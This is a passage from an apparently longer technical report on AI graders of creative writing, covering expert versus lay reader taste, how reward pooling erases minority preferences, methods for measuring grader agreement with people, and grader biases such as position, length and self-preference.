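The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American postgraduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Each assignment included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what the new passage should contain. The writers produced 150 passages of 200 to 450 words, three for each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material and wrote one passage each per author. This is in-context prompting, in which the examples are in the prompt and the model doesn't change. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further)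 on the complete works of 30 living authors and compared its imitations with the human ones in 90 pairs.

The 28 writers then acted as expert judges, though never of their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people recruited online from the US and the UK. Neither group knew which passages came from a model. Three experts and five lay judges read each pair. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the majority preferred the human passage.

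| Judges | Model's method | Better writing | Closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | In-context prompting | 82.7% | 72.0% |
| Lay judges | In-context prompting | 44.0% | 52.7% |
| Experts | Fine-tuning | 37.8% | 18.9% |
| Lay judges | Fine-tuning | 31.1% | 20.0% |

The experts strongly preferred human writing to that of the prompted models, but preferred the fine-tuned model's writing in 62.2% of pairs. According to the paper's abstract, lay judges consistently preferred AI writing. On quality, they chose the AI passage more often under both methods, but only 56% of the time under in-context prompting, which the paper describes as no clear preference.

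The lay judges also agreed with one another much less than the experts did (kappa of 0.07 to 0.22 for writing quality, compared with 0.41 to 0.67), so a different five lay judges might often have reached a different verdict.

The two groups explained their choices differently. Lay judges often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Experts wrote more and pointed to particular lines, images and the narrator's perspective. Two experts separately criticised the same passage in the style of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much.

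Because the same experts judged both kinds of AI writing, the reversal probably came from the texts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrasing and ornate language that experts had used to tell AI text from human text. The gap between experts and lay readers on quality also shrank, from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. Graders tuned to lay and expert taste might therefore give nearly the same verdicts on polished writing, but very different ones on writing with faults that mainly experts notice. A developer should compare the two groups' judgements on the kind of text the policy model writes.

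The experiment doesn't show which group would prefer AI's original fiction, because the passages were short imitations with the content supplied, the human writers may not have been good mimics, and the models date from 2024. Expert taste was also less settled than one would infer from the kappa. Interviewed after learning which passages were AI-generated, one writer worried about having judged mainly on readability and chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

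An AI grader's scores may also match one group's taste better than the other's. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 mark the novel phrases in a passage and the phrases that lacked pragmaticality, their term for fitting the context. They then tested whether the number of each, adjusted for the passage's length, predicted which of two passages people preferred.

The experts compared imitations of famous authors and tended to prefer passages in which GPT-5 found more novel phrases. Each step up the novelty scale multiplied a passage's odds of winning by 1.88. The pragmaticality scores didn't predict the experts' choices. The crowd consisted of users of LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. For them, each step up the novelty scale multiplied the odds by 1.24, and the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Phrases that GPT-5 marked as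 out of place did lower a passage's odds of winning with the crowd, with an odds ratio of 0.77.

The grader's novelty scores therefore helped predict both groups' preferences, but its pragmaticality scores helped predict only the crowd's. Some of this difference may arise because the experts and the crowd again read different texts. Still, a developer who uses such a grader to penalise misplaced phrases may be training a model towards the crowd's taste without having chosen to.

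### What pooling does to a minority taste

Suppose 60% of readers prefer plain prose and 40% prefer ornate prose. A reward model trained on all their comparisons correctly learns that plain prose wins with a probability of 0.6, so it scores plain prose about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 0.6 / 0.4. But a policy model trained only to maximise that score will write plain prose every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem that, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy model always gives the highest-scoring answer.

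The penalty softens this effect, but it also preserves the starting model's habits. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calculates how often the trained model will write each style by multiplying the starting model's probability of writing it by the reward model's preference for it, then rescaling so the results add up to 100%. If the reward model's preference for plain prose is 60%, a model that starts by writing it half the time will end up writing it 60% of the time. One that starts at 90% will end at 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or 93%. If the penalty is a tenth as strong, even the model that started at half will write plain prose 98% of the time.

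Variety alone wouldn't help these readers much. If the model always writes plain prose, 60 of 100 readers get the style they prefer. If it wrote ornate prose at random 40% of the time, only 52 would on average (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). The model can give all 100 their preferred style only if it has some information about who is asking.

An AI grader can leave minority preferences out of the data before training starts. If 60% of readers prefer the plain version of each story and the grader always picks the majority's choice, the labels will show a 100% preference for the plain version.

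One solution is to keep a separate reward for each kind of reader. Marco and colleagues' individual models are a small example, though many of their readers had judged only a few texts, which makes a personal model hard to train. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a way to personalise a language model by merging models, and compares stories from the viewpoints of different readers. One is the fiction editor of a literary magazine, who values restraint and precise images, marks stories down for clichés and melodrama, and gives no credit for extra length.

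Written descriptions like this take little work to write, and a developer can use one without averaging it with the others. But a grader told to judge like an editor may not give the verdicts an editor would, so real editors still need to check a sample.

### Experts, target readers or general users

One argument for matching experts is that they agree with one another more than non-experts do and give reasons that a developer can turn into criteria. Their taste may also be easier to write down. Spangher and colleagues found that criteria predicted which stories would appear on best-of lists as well as the full model did, but captured only 57% of the shared preference in Reddit votes. A rubric therefore fits expert taste better than popular taste, even though expertise is supposed to be hard to explain.

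Experts are expensive, though, and may share a narrow training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for each batch of ten quality comparisons, and one of their writers compared AI's uniform voice to the sameness that American writing programmes encourage. Experts may also value different qualities from users, such as someone who wants a cheerful birthday poem.

Target readers are the best choice when a product has a clear audience. A publisher of bear stories should ask parents and children, even if critics find the results dull. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) applies this principle to language in its test of English and Chinese writing preferences. The test's designers adapted the Chinese prompts to Mandarin writing conventions and had native speakers score the answers. A general chatbot has no single audience, however, and recruiting judges for each possible one would take a lot of time and money.

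General users are the easiest to consult. *LitBench* (2025), a test for graders of creative writing, uses votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories. This gives ordinary readers a say without requiring the developer to choose an elite. But votes can depend on things outside the story, such as the time of posting, and a single reward based on them has the pooling problem.

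Training annotators can make their scores more consistent, but it also narrows the range of tastes those scores represent. The 11 annotators for *Beyond Correctness* had eight hours of training, including practice on 50 examples with agreed answers, before scoring texts from 0 to 3. The dataset included a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This filter gives a grader clear answers to match but removes many of the pairs on which readers' tastes differ most, so a high score on such a test isn't evidence that the grader can handle those disagreements.

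A developer of a general chatbot can use different people's taste for different criteria. Experts are the better source for criteria about faults such as clichés and over-explaining, which they can identify and describe, while users know better what tone, length and difficulty they want and can often specify them in the prompt. For those qualities, the grader then only has to check whether the story fits the request, which is much closer to a question that a written rule can settle.

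## Measuring a grader against human readers of creative writing

Once a developer has decided whose taste a grader should match, they can test it by having the grader and those readers judge the same stories. In studies of creative writing, agreement has ranged from chance to almost human level, and much of that range comes from how researchers set up the test.

### How to run the test

The developer first collects texts like those the policy model will write, adds some written by people, and removes anything that reveals the author. Several readers judge each text independently, and the developer measures their agreement with a statistic such as kappa. Their level of agreement limits how well any grader can do. The grader then answers the same questions about the same texts.

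Judges can either score each story or choose between two. *UniCreative* (2026), a method for training models on creative writing, favours pairs because a mark of 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed point of comparison. The developer should run each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for position. If the judges give scores, the grader should score one quality at a time. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, first had a model score 11 qualities of a story together. The scores were so closely correlated that they couldn't be used to tell a fluent but derivative story from a rough but original one.

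It is also worth running the grader more than once on the same text. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, ran a grader three times on the same text and found its judgements consistent only 40% of the time.

For pairs of stories, the usual measure is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the grader picks the story that readers preferred. Guessing gives 50% on average, and the fewer the pairs, the further above 50% a score must be to show that the grader is doing better than guessing. With 100 pairs, a grader that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and with 1,200 pairs that range shrinks to between 47% and 53%.

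Studies usually compare two judges' scores with a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the judges order the stories and ignores how generous each judge is. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of stories that both judges put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. If readers rank four versions of the bear story A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and the grader ranks them A, B, D, C, the judges disagree only about C and D, which is one of six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.2 means that the judges agree on 60% of pairs.

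Judges who score from 1 to 5 often give two stories the same mark, so researchers use a version called tau-b:

tau-b = (S − O) / √((S + O + R) × (S + O + G))

S is the number of pairs that the readers and the grader put in the same order, O is the number they put in opposite orders, R is the number that only the readers tied, and G is the number that only the grader tied. A grader that gives many stories the same score therefore gets a lower tau-b. Other researchers use Spearman's correlation, which compares the stories' ranks directly and also runs from −1 to 1.

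The developer also has to decide how to combine the readers' scores. If three readers give a story 2, 4 and 5, the median is 4 and the mean is 3.67. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) compared each candidate grader's scores with both the median and the mean on 80 stories. It also treated the grader as a fourth reader and measured agreement among all four.

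Finally, the developer should calculate the results separately for each genre and for human and AI texts. Suppose readers score 50 AI stories slightly higher, on average, than 50 human ones, and the grader gives every AI story 5 and every human story 4. Tau across all 100 stories will probably be positive, even though the grader can't tell a good AI story from a bad one.

### Full marks for AI stories

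Tutone and colleagues tested a grader on 200 short stories. Users of r/WritingPrompts wrote 100 of them, and five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, wrote 20 each. A group of 115 people gave 441 ratings, about two per story, scoring 11 qualities from 1 to 5. The grader, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, used the same definitions and scale. Neither the people nor the grader knew who had written each story. The table shows the average scores for six of the qualities.

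| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Grader, human stories | Grader, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People scored the two sets similarly, with statistically significant differences only in elaboration (richness of detail) and authenticity (a genuine personal voice). They scored the AI stories higher on both. The grader scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, and gave them a perfect average of 5.00 on six: effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity.

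The grader's preference for AI stories is clearest on novelty, where its gap between the two sets was 0.70 and the readers' gap was 0.15. On surprise, readers scored the human stories slightly higher, while the grader favoured the AI ones. On overall creativity, the grader's gap was 0.10 and the readers' was 0.11, so those averages are poor evidence of favouritism. A bigger problem is that the grader gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, so these scores can't be used to choose the best of a model's stories.

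Constant scores don't rank the stories, so tau is undefined for them. Tutone and colleagues therefore calculated it only for the human stories. Tau was highest for elaboration, at 0.31. It was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so the grader's scores were almost unrelated to how surprising people found the stories. The values for effectiveness, novelty and usefulness were also too low to distinguish from zero.

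Some of this weakness comes from the grader's high scores, which averaged 4.90 for the creativity of the human stories. If, for example, it gave 90 stories a 5 and 10 a 4, it would have given both stories the same score in 4,050 of the 4,950 possible pairs. The grader might do better if it had to choose between two stories.

The human ratings were also noisy. Each story had about two ratings, so one reader's taste could move the average a lot, which lowers tau even for an accurate grader. Participants, 91% of whom were native Italian speakers, could read each story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose Italian read them in an AI's wording, which may have made the human and AI stories seem more alike. The two groups of stories also responded to different prompts.

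The study used only one dataset and one grader, which was older than the models whose stories it scored. Tutone and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check whether leading commercial models have the same bias.

The study also tested measures that need no grader. The Creativity Index estimates how much of a story is new by searching a huge collection of web text for matching word sequences. For each length from 5 to 12 words, it calculates the share of the story's words that are not in any matching sequence of at least that length, then adds up the shares. Its correlation with readers' scores was 0.07 for creativity and at most 0.11 for any other quality. Other counts, such as vocabulary variety and repeated sentence patterns, did little better, and their strongest positive correlation was 0.29.

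These counts can still help identify who wrote a text. Lu and colleagues found a Creativity Index of 0.72 for human narratives and 0.53 for AI ones, but also that changing the range of sequence lengths could double the difference between two cases.

### What graders reward

One explanation for the mismatch is that graders reward detail and fluent prose, while readers care more about novelty and surprise. Tutone and colleagues found that readers' creativity scores were most strongly associated with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The grader's creativity scores were most strongly associated with elaboration and had no relationship with surprise. A version of the bear story with a richly described beach and a predictable ending would therefore tend to get a higher score from the grader than a plainer version with a twist.

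The grader also tended to give lower scores on all 11 qualities to stories with higher perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely ones. The grader therefore tended to rate predictable stories as more original, and the relationship was stronger for originality and novelty than for creativity and surprise. Human readers also slightly preferred predictable text, perhaps because it is easier to read, but the correlations were weak, with the strongest at −0.23 for effectiveness.

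An experiment by Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, supports only part of this explanation. It compared seven graders, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with five human raters on 200 short Persian literary texts. On the human-written texts, the average correlation between graders and raters was 0.40 for originality, 0.35 for elaboration and 0.30 for fluency, but only 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. The graders did best on originality, which the explanation doesn't predict, and worst on whether a text was moving or appealing. The texts were often a single sentence, so an original image may have been easier to spot than an original plot would be in a story.

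More elaborate procedures didn't help consistently. Modarres and colleagues tried giving the graders examples of human scores, having three models vote, and having models debate. They also had graders compare each text with a reference text, but the results depended heavily on which reference they chose. Simple measures of word variety and novelty agreed with people about as well as the best single grader, or better, although Tutone and colleagues found little value in their own simple counts.

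Graders do much better at checking whether a text follows instructions than at judging how good the writing is. For *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), reviewers judged 30 pairs of texts on both, with one reviewer per pair. The grader matched the reviewer 63.3% of the time on instructions and 40.0% on writing quality. Reviewers could also declare a tie, so guessing would match them only about a third of the time if all three outcomes were equally common. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.54 for instructions and 0.08 for quality. With only 30 pairs, these figures are imprecise, but the gap between instructions and quality is large.

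It is less clear why a grader would favour elaborate or predictable text. Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, so it might also make the model prefer predictable writing as a grader. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this with OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released versions from four stages of training. The model's writing changed far more reliably than its grading preferences, and its preference for predictable text barely shifted.

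*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt AI graders. It compared stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that don't. The grader chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while seven readers gave those stories only 55.2% of their 420 votes. In the 20 pairs from DeepSeek models, readers leaned towards the model that didn't reason, yet the grader chose the reasoning model's story in 19. The reasoning models' stories were also harder for another model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the grader's choices.

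### Choosing between two texts

Larger tests use pairs of texts, such as the 1,800 pairs of AI texts in *Beyond Correctness*, which cover eight genres in English and Chinese. The researchers first removed answers with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt, so that the remaining texts would differ only in style, creativity and emotional effect. On average, 14 AI graders chose the annotators' favourite 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. The annotators clearly preferred one text to the other. On their scale of 0 to 3, the preferred English texts averaged 2.9 and the others 1.6.

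Individual graders' scores varied widely around the average. On the English pairs, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. With 1,200 English pairs, the gap between o3 and the other two is too large to be due to chance.

Reward models averaged 58.2%, but one model produced most of that advantage. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, while the other six averaged about 54.5% across the two languages. Two of the reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Although the researchers screened out pairs with large differences in length, the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840. A model that favours longer texts could therefore score above chance without judging the writing well.

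The results by genre need even more caution. In English, o3 scored 72.0% on poetry (18 of 25 pairs) and 21.7% on scripts (5 of 23). Guessing would rarely produce a score as low as 5 of 23. On the English scripts, 13 of the 14 graders scored below 50%, so they seem to share a preference that the annotators didn't have. On the Chinese scripts, however, 13 of the 14 scored above 50%, though there appear to be only 11 pairs. A few unusual scripts could have caused both patterns.

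The instructions may also have contributed to the disagreement. The annotators had detailed guidelines for each genre, which for scripts covered stage directions, set design and sound effects. The researchers told the AI graders only to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. A person given the same short instructions might also have disagreed with the annotators.

Because AI graders share preferences, a developer also can't check one against another. *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of long writing, found that five graders' scores correlated with one another at more than 0.5, but the GLM and GPT graders' scores correlated very poorly with those of human experts. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.67.

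### Newer graders and the order of the texts

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested newer graders on five kinds of long text. For creative writing they used 263 pairs from *Beyond Correctness*, so their results aren't independent evidence about how hard creative writing is for graders to judge. They gave each grader every pair in both orders. Average accuracy was 57.8%, and giving the graders written criteria made almost no difference.

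Some graders do poorly largely because the order of the texts affects their choices. When a grader sees a pair in both orders and picks the first text each time, it is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, leaves out those pairs to show the grader's accuracy when it picks the same text in both orders.

| Grader | Accuracy | Pairs where the choice depended on order | Accuracy on the remaining pairs |
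|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 67.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 54.9% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice in 163 of the 263 pairs when the order of the two texts was reversed, but it agreed with the annotators on 72 of the other 100. A developer could use it on those pairs and have people judge the rest. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its choice but agreed with the annotators only slightly more often than chance, so consistency isn't evidence of good judgement. GPT-5.2 did poorly on both consistency and agreement with the annotators.

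The smallest model in the table was the most accurate overall, so a developer can't assume that a stronger general model will be a better judge of fiction. Stronger models have appeared since this test, and a developer should repeat the comparison before using one as a grader.

### Evidence that graders can work

Graders have done much better on stories written by people. *LitBench*, the test based on Reddit votes, contains 2,480 pairs of these stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general grader, picked the more popular story 73% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% and GPT-4.1 70%. Small open models did much worse, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 58%.

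A Llama model of the same size reached 78% after training on 43,827 pairs with known votes. A strong general grader is therefore a reasonable substitute on this task when there is no human preference data, but a much smaller reward model trained on such data is more accurate and cheaper to run.

This result depended on how the researchers selected pairs of stories. Older posts have had more time to collect votes, so they only used pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. They also required at least 10 votes for each story and left out pairs with similar vote counts. Longer stories still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until shorter and longer stories were equally likely to win. When they trained a model on pairs chosen without regard to posting time, its accuracy levelled off at 65%. Without the correction for length, it levelled off at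 70%, and the model usually preferred the longer story.

Several differences may explain why graders scored 73% here and 53.9% in *Beyond Correctness*. Stories by Reddit users may vary in more obvious ways than AI texts already screened for errors. *LitBench* also tried several sets of instructions for each family of models and kept the most accurate. Some of those instructions told the grader to predict Reddit votes, which specified whose taste it should match.

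The trained reward model's accuracy fell from 78% when the researchers moved from human stories to AI ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Crowdworkers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Part of the fall may come from comparing the model with individual readers, whose judgements vary more than pooled votes. But the 57% is more relevant to a developer grading a policy model's stories.

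Researchers disagree about whether training a grader on preferences always helps. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained on reader reviews that matched human ratings of novels better than GPT-4o did. It also describes a study in which training a model on human story ratings was no better than asking a model for a score.

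The evidence on whether reasoning helps graders is also mixed. Reward models in *LitBench* that learned to explain a choice before making it fell to 72%, yet the best reward model in *Beyond Correctness* reasons first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that graders trained to reason judged creative writing more accurately than those that answered directly. But its standard of quality was a Qwen3 model, so the result doesn't show that reasoning brings a grader closer to human readers.

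Graders do not always prefer AI writing. Lu and colleagues' grader gave human narratives an average of 2.69 out of 5 and AI narratives 2.02. Some of the human texts were film synopses, which may be harder for AI to beat than Reddit users' stories. Lu and colleagues reported the grader set-up that worked best after many trials, so the result shows what a well-tuned grader can do.

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), 67% of preference ratings favoured the AI story as more enjoyable than the human one. A grader that picks the AI story more often may therefore be matching readers' preferences, and only comparing its choices with theirs can show whether it favours AI stories more than they do.

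Some recent tests found closer agreement. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a grader's overall scores for 15 long stories correlated at 0.55 with human scores. On average, the grader scored 5.7 points out of 100 higher than human readers, but the readers differed from one another by 7.5 points on plot and 9 points on style. Higher scores do little harm if the developer only wants to know which system writes better and the grader is equally generous to all of them.

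The highest agreement comes from *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), which checked a grader against people on 100 samples. The grader agreed with them 89.9% of the time, and they agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. The grader matched people slightly less well than they matched one another on measures of quality, and slightly better on measures of diversity. The diversity result is less impressive than it looks, because the study compared the grader with the readers' combined judgement, which is steadier than any one reader's. Agreement near 90% may also be largely due to chance if most samples got the same label.

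## Testing a grader for its own preferences

A grader can agree with readers fairly often and still make most of its mistakes in one direction, for example by choosing the longer text whenever a pair is close. To find such a bias, a developer changes one feature that shouldn't affect the verdict and checks whether the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with a test called MT-Bench. They reported that graders favoured texts because of their position, their length, or because the grader had written them itself.

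### Order of presentation

A grader reads two texts as one long input, so swapping their order changes the input, and its training doesn't guarantee the same answer. Some graders favour the first text and others favour the second.

Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of bear stories and picks the first story in 62 of them. The developer then swaps the order of every pair, and the grader picks the first story in 58. That makes 120 of 200 verdicts, or 60%. Every story came first once, so a grader that ignored position would have picked the first story 50% of the time. The position effect is 10 percentage points.

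The same counts show how much the stories themselves mattered. The story that came first in the original order won 62 times in that position and 42 times when it came second, an average of 52%. Position moved its win rate 10 points above or below that average.

Averaging the two orders removes those 10 points, but it can't recover a verdict on pairs where the grader followed position, because each story wins once and the pair is tied. The developer can't tell from the totals how many pairs tied. The grader must have picked whichever story came first in both orders on 20 more pairs than it picked whichever came second (62 + 58 − 100), so its verdict reversed on at least 20 pairs. But the same totals would fit 96 reversals, which would leave only four usable pairs. The developer therefore has to record both verdicts for every pair.

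Averaging also doesn't remove a bias toward a feature of the text itself, such as length, because a longer story is longer in both positions. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that a reversal doesn't mean swapping made the grader worse.

Some reversals come from a grader's indecision rather than the order of the texts. If a grader prefers one text and picks it with probability p in either order, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used this limit to check four families of open models on 194 prompts. The verdict reversed in 55.4% of pairs overall and in 78.8% for Google's Gemma. Gemma's rate is about what they would expect from a grader that picked the first text 88% of the time, whatever it contained.

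Some leading models have almost no position effect. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured it for 21 graders on MT-Bench, as in the example above. The effect was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, so running a grader several times with the answers in the same order won't expose this bias.

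A grader's preference for the first or second answer on one task doesn't predict its preference on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries. Order affected the verdict in 329 comparisons, and in 273 of those the model chose whichever text came second. A developer should measure this order bias on the kind of text the grader will mark.

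The order of the criteria in a rubric also affects a grader's rankings. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering them changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. The paper recommends shuffling the criteria at random, but adds that removing this effect doesn't necessarily bring a grader's judgements closer to people's.

### Length

Longer answers often contain more information, so a grader may reward length as if it were completeness. A developer can test for this by lengthening a text without adding content. For the bear story, the developer could insert a paragraph that retells the meeting with the seal in different words, then have the grader compare the padded story with the original in both orders. Readers should judge the same pairs, in case the extra paragraph improves the pacing. If the grader picks the padded version 70% of the time and readers pick it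 30% of the time, the grader has a length bias of 40 percentage points.

Two recent studies used an easier method and got very different results. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the grader's verdict and found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 graders. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had graders rank eight answers to a medical question and found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the list.

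The tasks differ enough to explain some of the gap. Ansari and colleagues listed completeness among their five criteria, and a longer medical answer may be more complete. Norman and colleagues used one set of instructions and warn against generalising from it. Neither team padded any answers, so neither result shows how a grader would score empty words. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), in an experiment that Ansari and colleagues describe, came closer to testing this. They paired long answers with unrelated questions, and the answers still scored highly.

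### Formatting and tone

Headings, bold type and a confident tone can make the same content look better to a grader. Formatting bias is the easiest to isolate, because a program can remove the formatting without changing any words. Isolating tone takes more work. The developer has a model rewrite a text to sound warmer or more certain, and a person checks that the facts or events are the same. The model will also add its own stylistic patterns, so it should produce a second rewrite that keeps the original tone, and the grader should compare the two rewrites.

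Restyling can also show how much graders' preference for their own answers depends on style. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrote both answers in each pair into a single style, and the preference fell by a third to a half, according to a review of this research in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). The style features that the rewriting removed therefore explain at most half of the preference.

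### Self-preference

Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could recognise their own summaries and tended to favour them. Self-preference is harder to measure than position bias, because a grader's own answer may be the better one. Testers can address this by having different graders judge the same answer.

Ansari and colleagues did this with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others place an answer fifth on average and its own writer places it third, the bias is 2 places. The average bias was 1.22 places, and every model favoured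 its own answers.

The table compares this measure with a simpler one, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a grader ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

| Grader | Places gained by its own answer | Comparisons won by its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The simpler measure mixes bias with quality. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other graders did. The better measure also has a weakness, because no answer can rank above first. The other graders already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its measured bias could hardly have exceeded one place. The table therefore can't show whether Claude Opus 5 is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol.

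Hiding the models' names from graders does little to prevent bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on a sample of 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The graders seem to respond to something in the text itself. The researchers have not finished comparing the graders with physicians, so it is unclear which graders' rankings doctors would endorse.

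One possible reason graders favour their own family of models is that its text is familiar to them. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families. No grader marked its own output, but graders in each family gave their sibling models' answers more support than graders in other families did, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Adjusting for predictability shrank this effect by 61%. The researchers caution that this is an association, since something else could make a text both predictable and good.

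Their data also show how easily differences in answer quality can distort a test for bias. Comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for other families made Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 points, and the Yi models unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Once the researchers held the answers fixed, both families had a bias of 7.6 points.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that graders misjudge answers to questions they can't answer themselves, whoever wrote them. After correcting for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, though those examples accounted for most of the measured effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in a multilingual test. The evidence closest to creative writing comes from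 *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which graders compared pieces of feedback on the same story. Gemma and Llama favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own.

Comparing graders from different families can only reveal preferences on which the families differ. If every model favours AI text more than people do, the comparison will not show it. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between a human's and an AI's description of the same product, scientific paper or film. Żatuchin looked in their data for both a shared preference for AI text and a model's extra preference for its own. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Beyond that shared preference, a model's extra preference for its own text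 was only 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin declares a commercial interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. Even so, models and people differed by at least 41 points on GPT-4's descriptions, far more than any plausible preference for a model's own text in the same data.

### Human and AI drafts in LitReview Arena

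*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how far that common taste can distort a ranking of scientific literature reviews. In the study, 105 researchers compared pairs of anonymous drafts on topics they knew. People wrote some of the drafts, and nine AI systems wrote the rest. The researchers made about 3,000 judgements, each on literature coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for future research and overall usefulness. Zhao and colleagues converted these into chess-style Elo ratings.

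The experts rated human drafts highest for overall usefulness, at 1,669, with GPT-5.2 second at 1,449. That gap means the human draft should win about 78% of the time. An AI grader, Qwen3 235B, then judged a sample of 500 of the same comparisons. Its judgements produced ratings of 310 for human drafts and 2,490 for GPT-5.2, which implies that GPT-5.2 would win practically every time.

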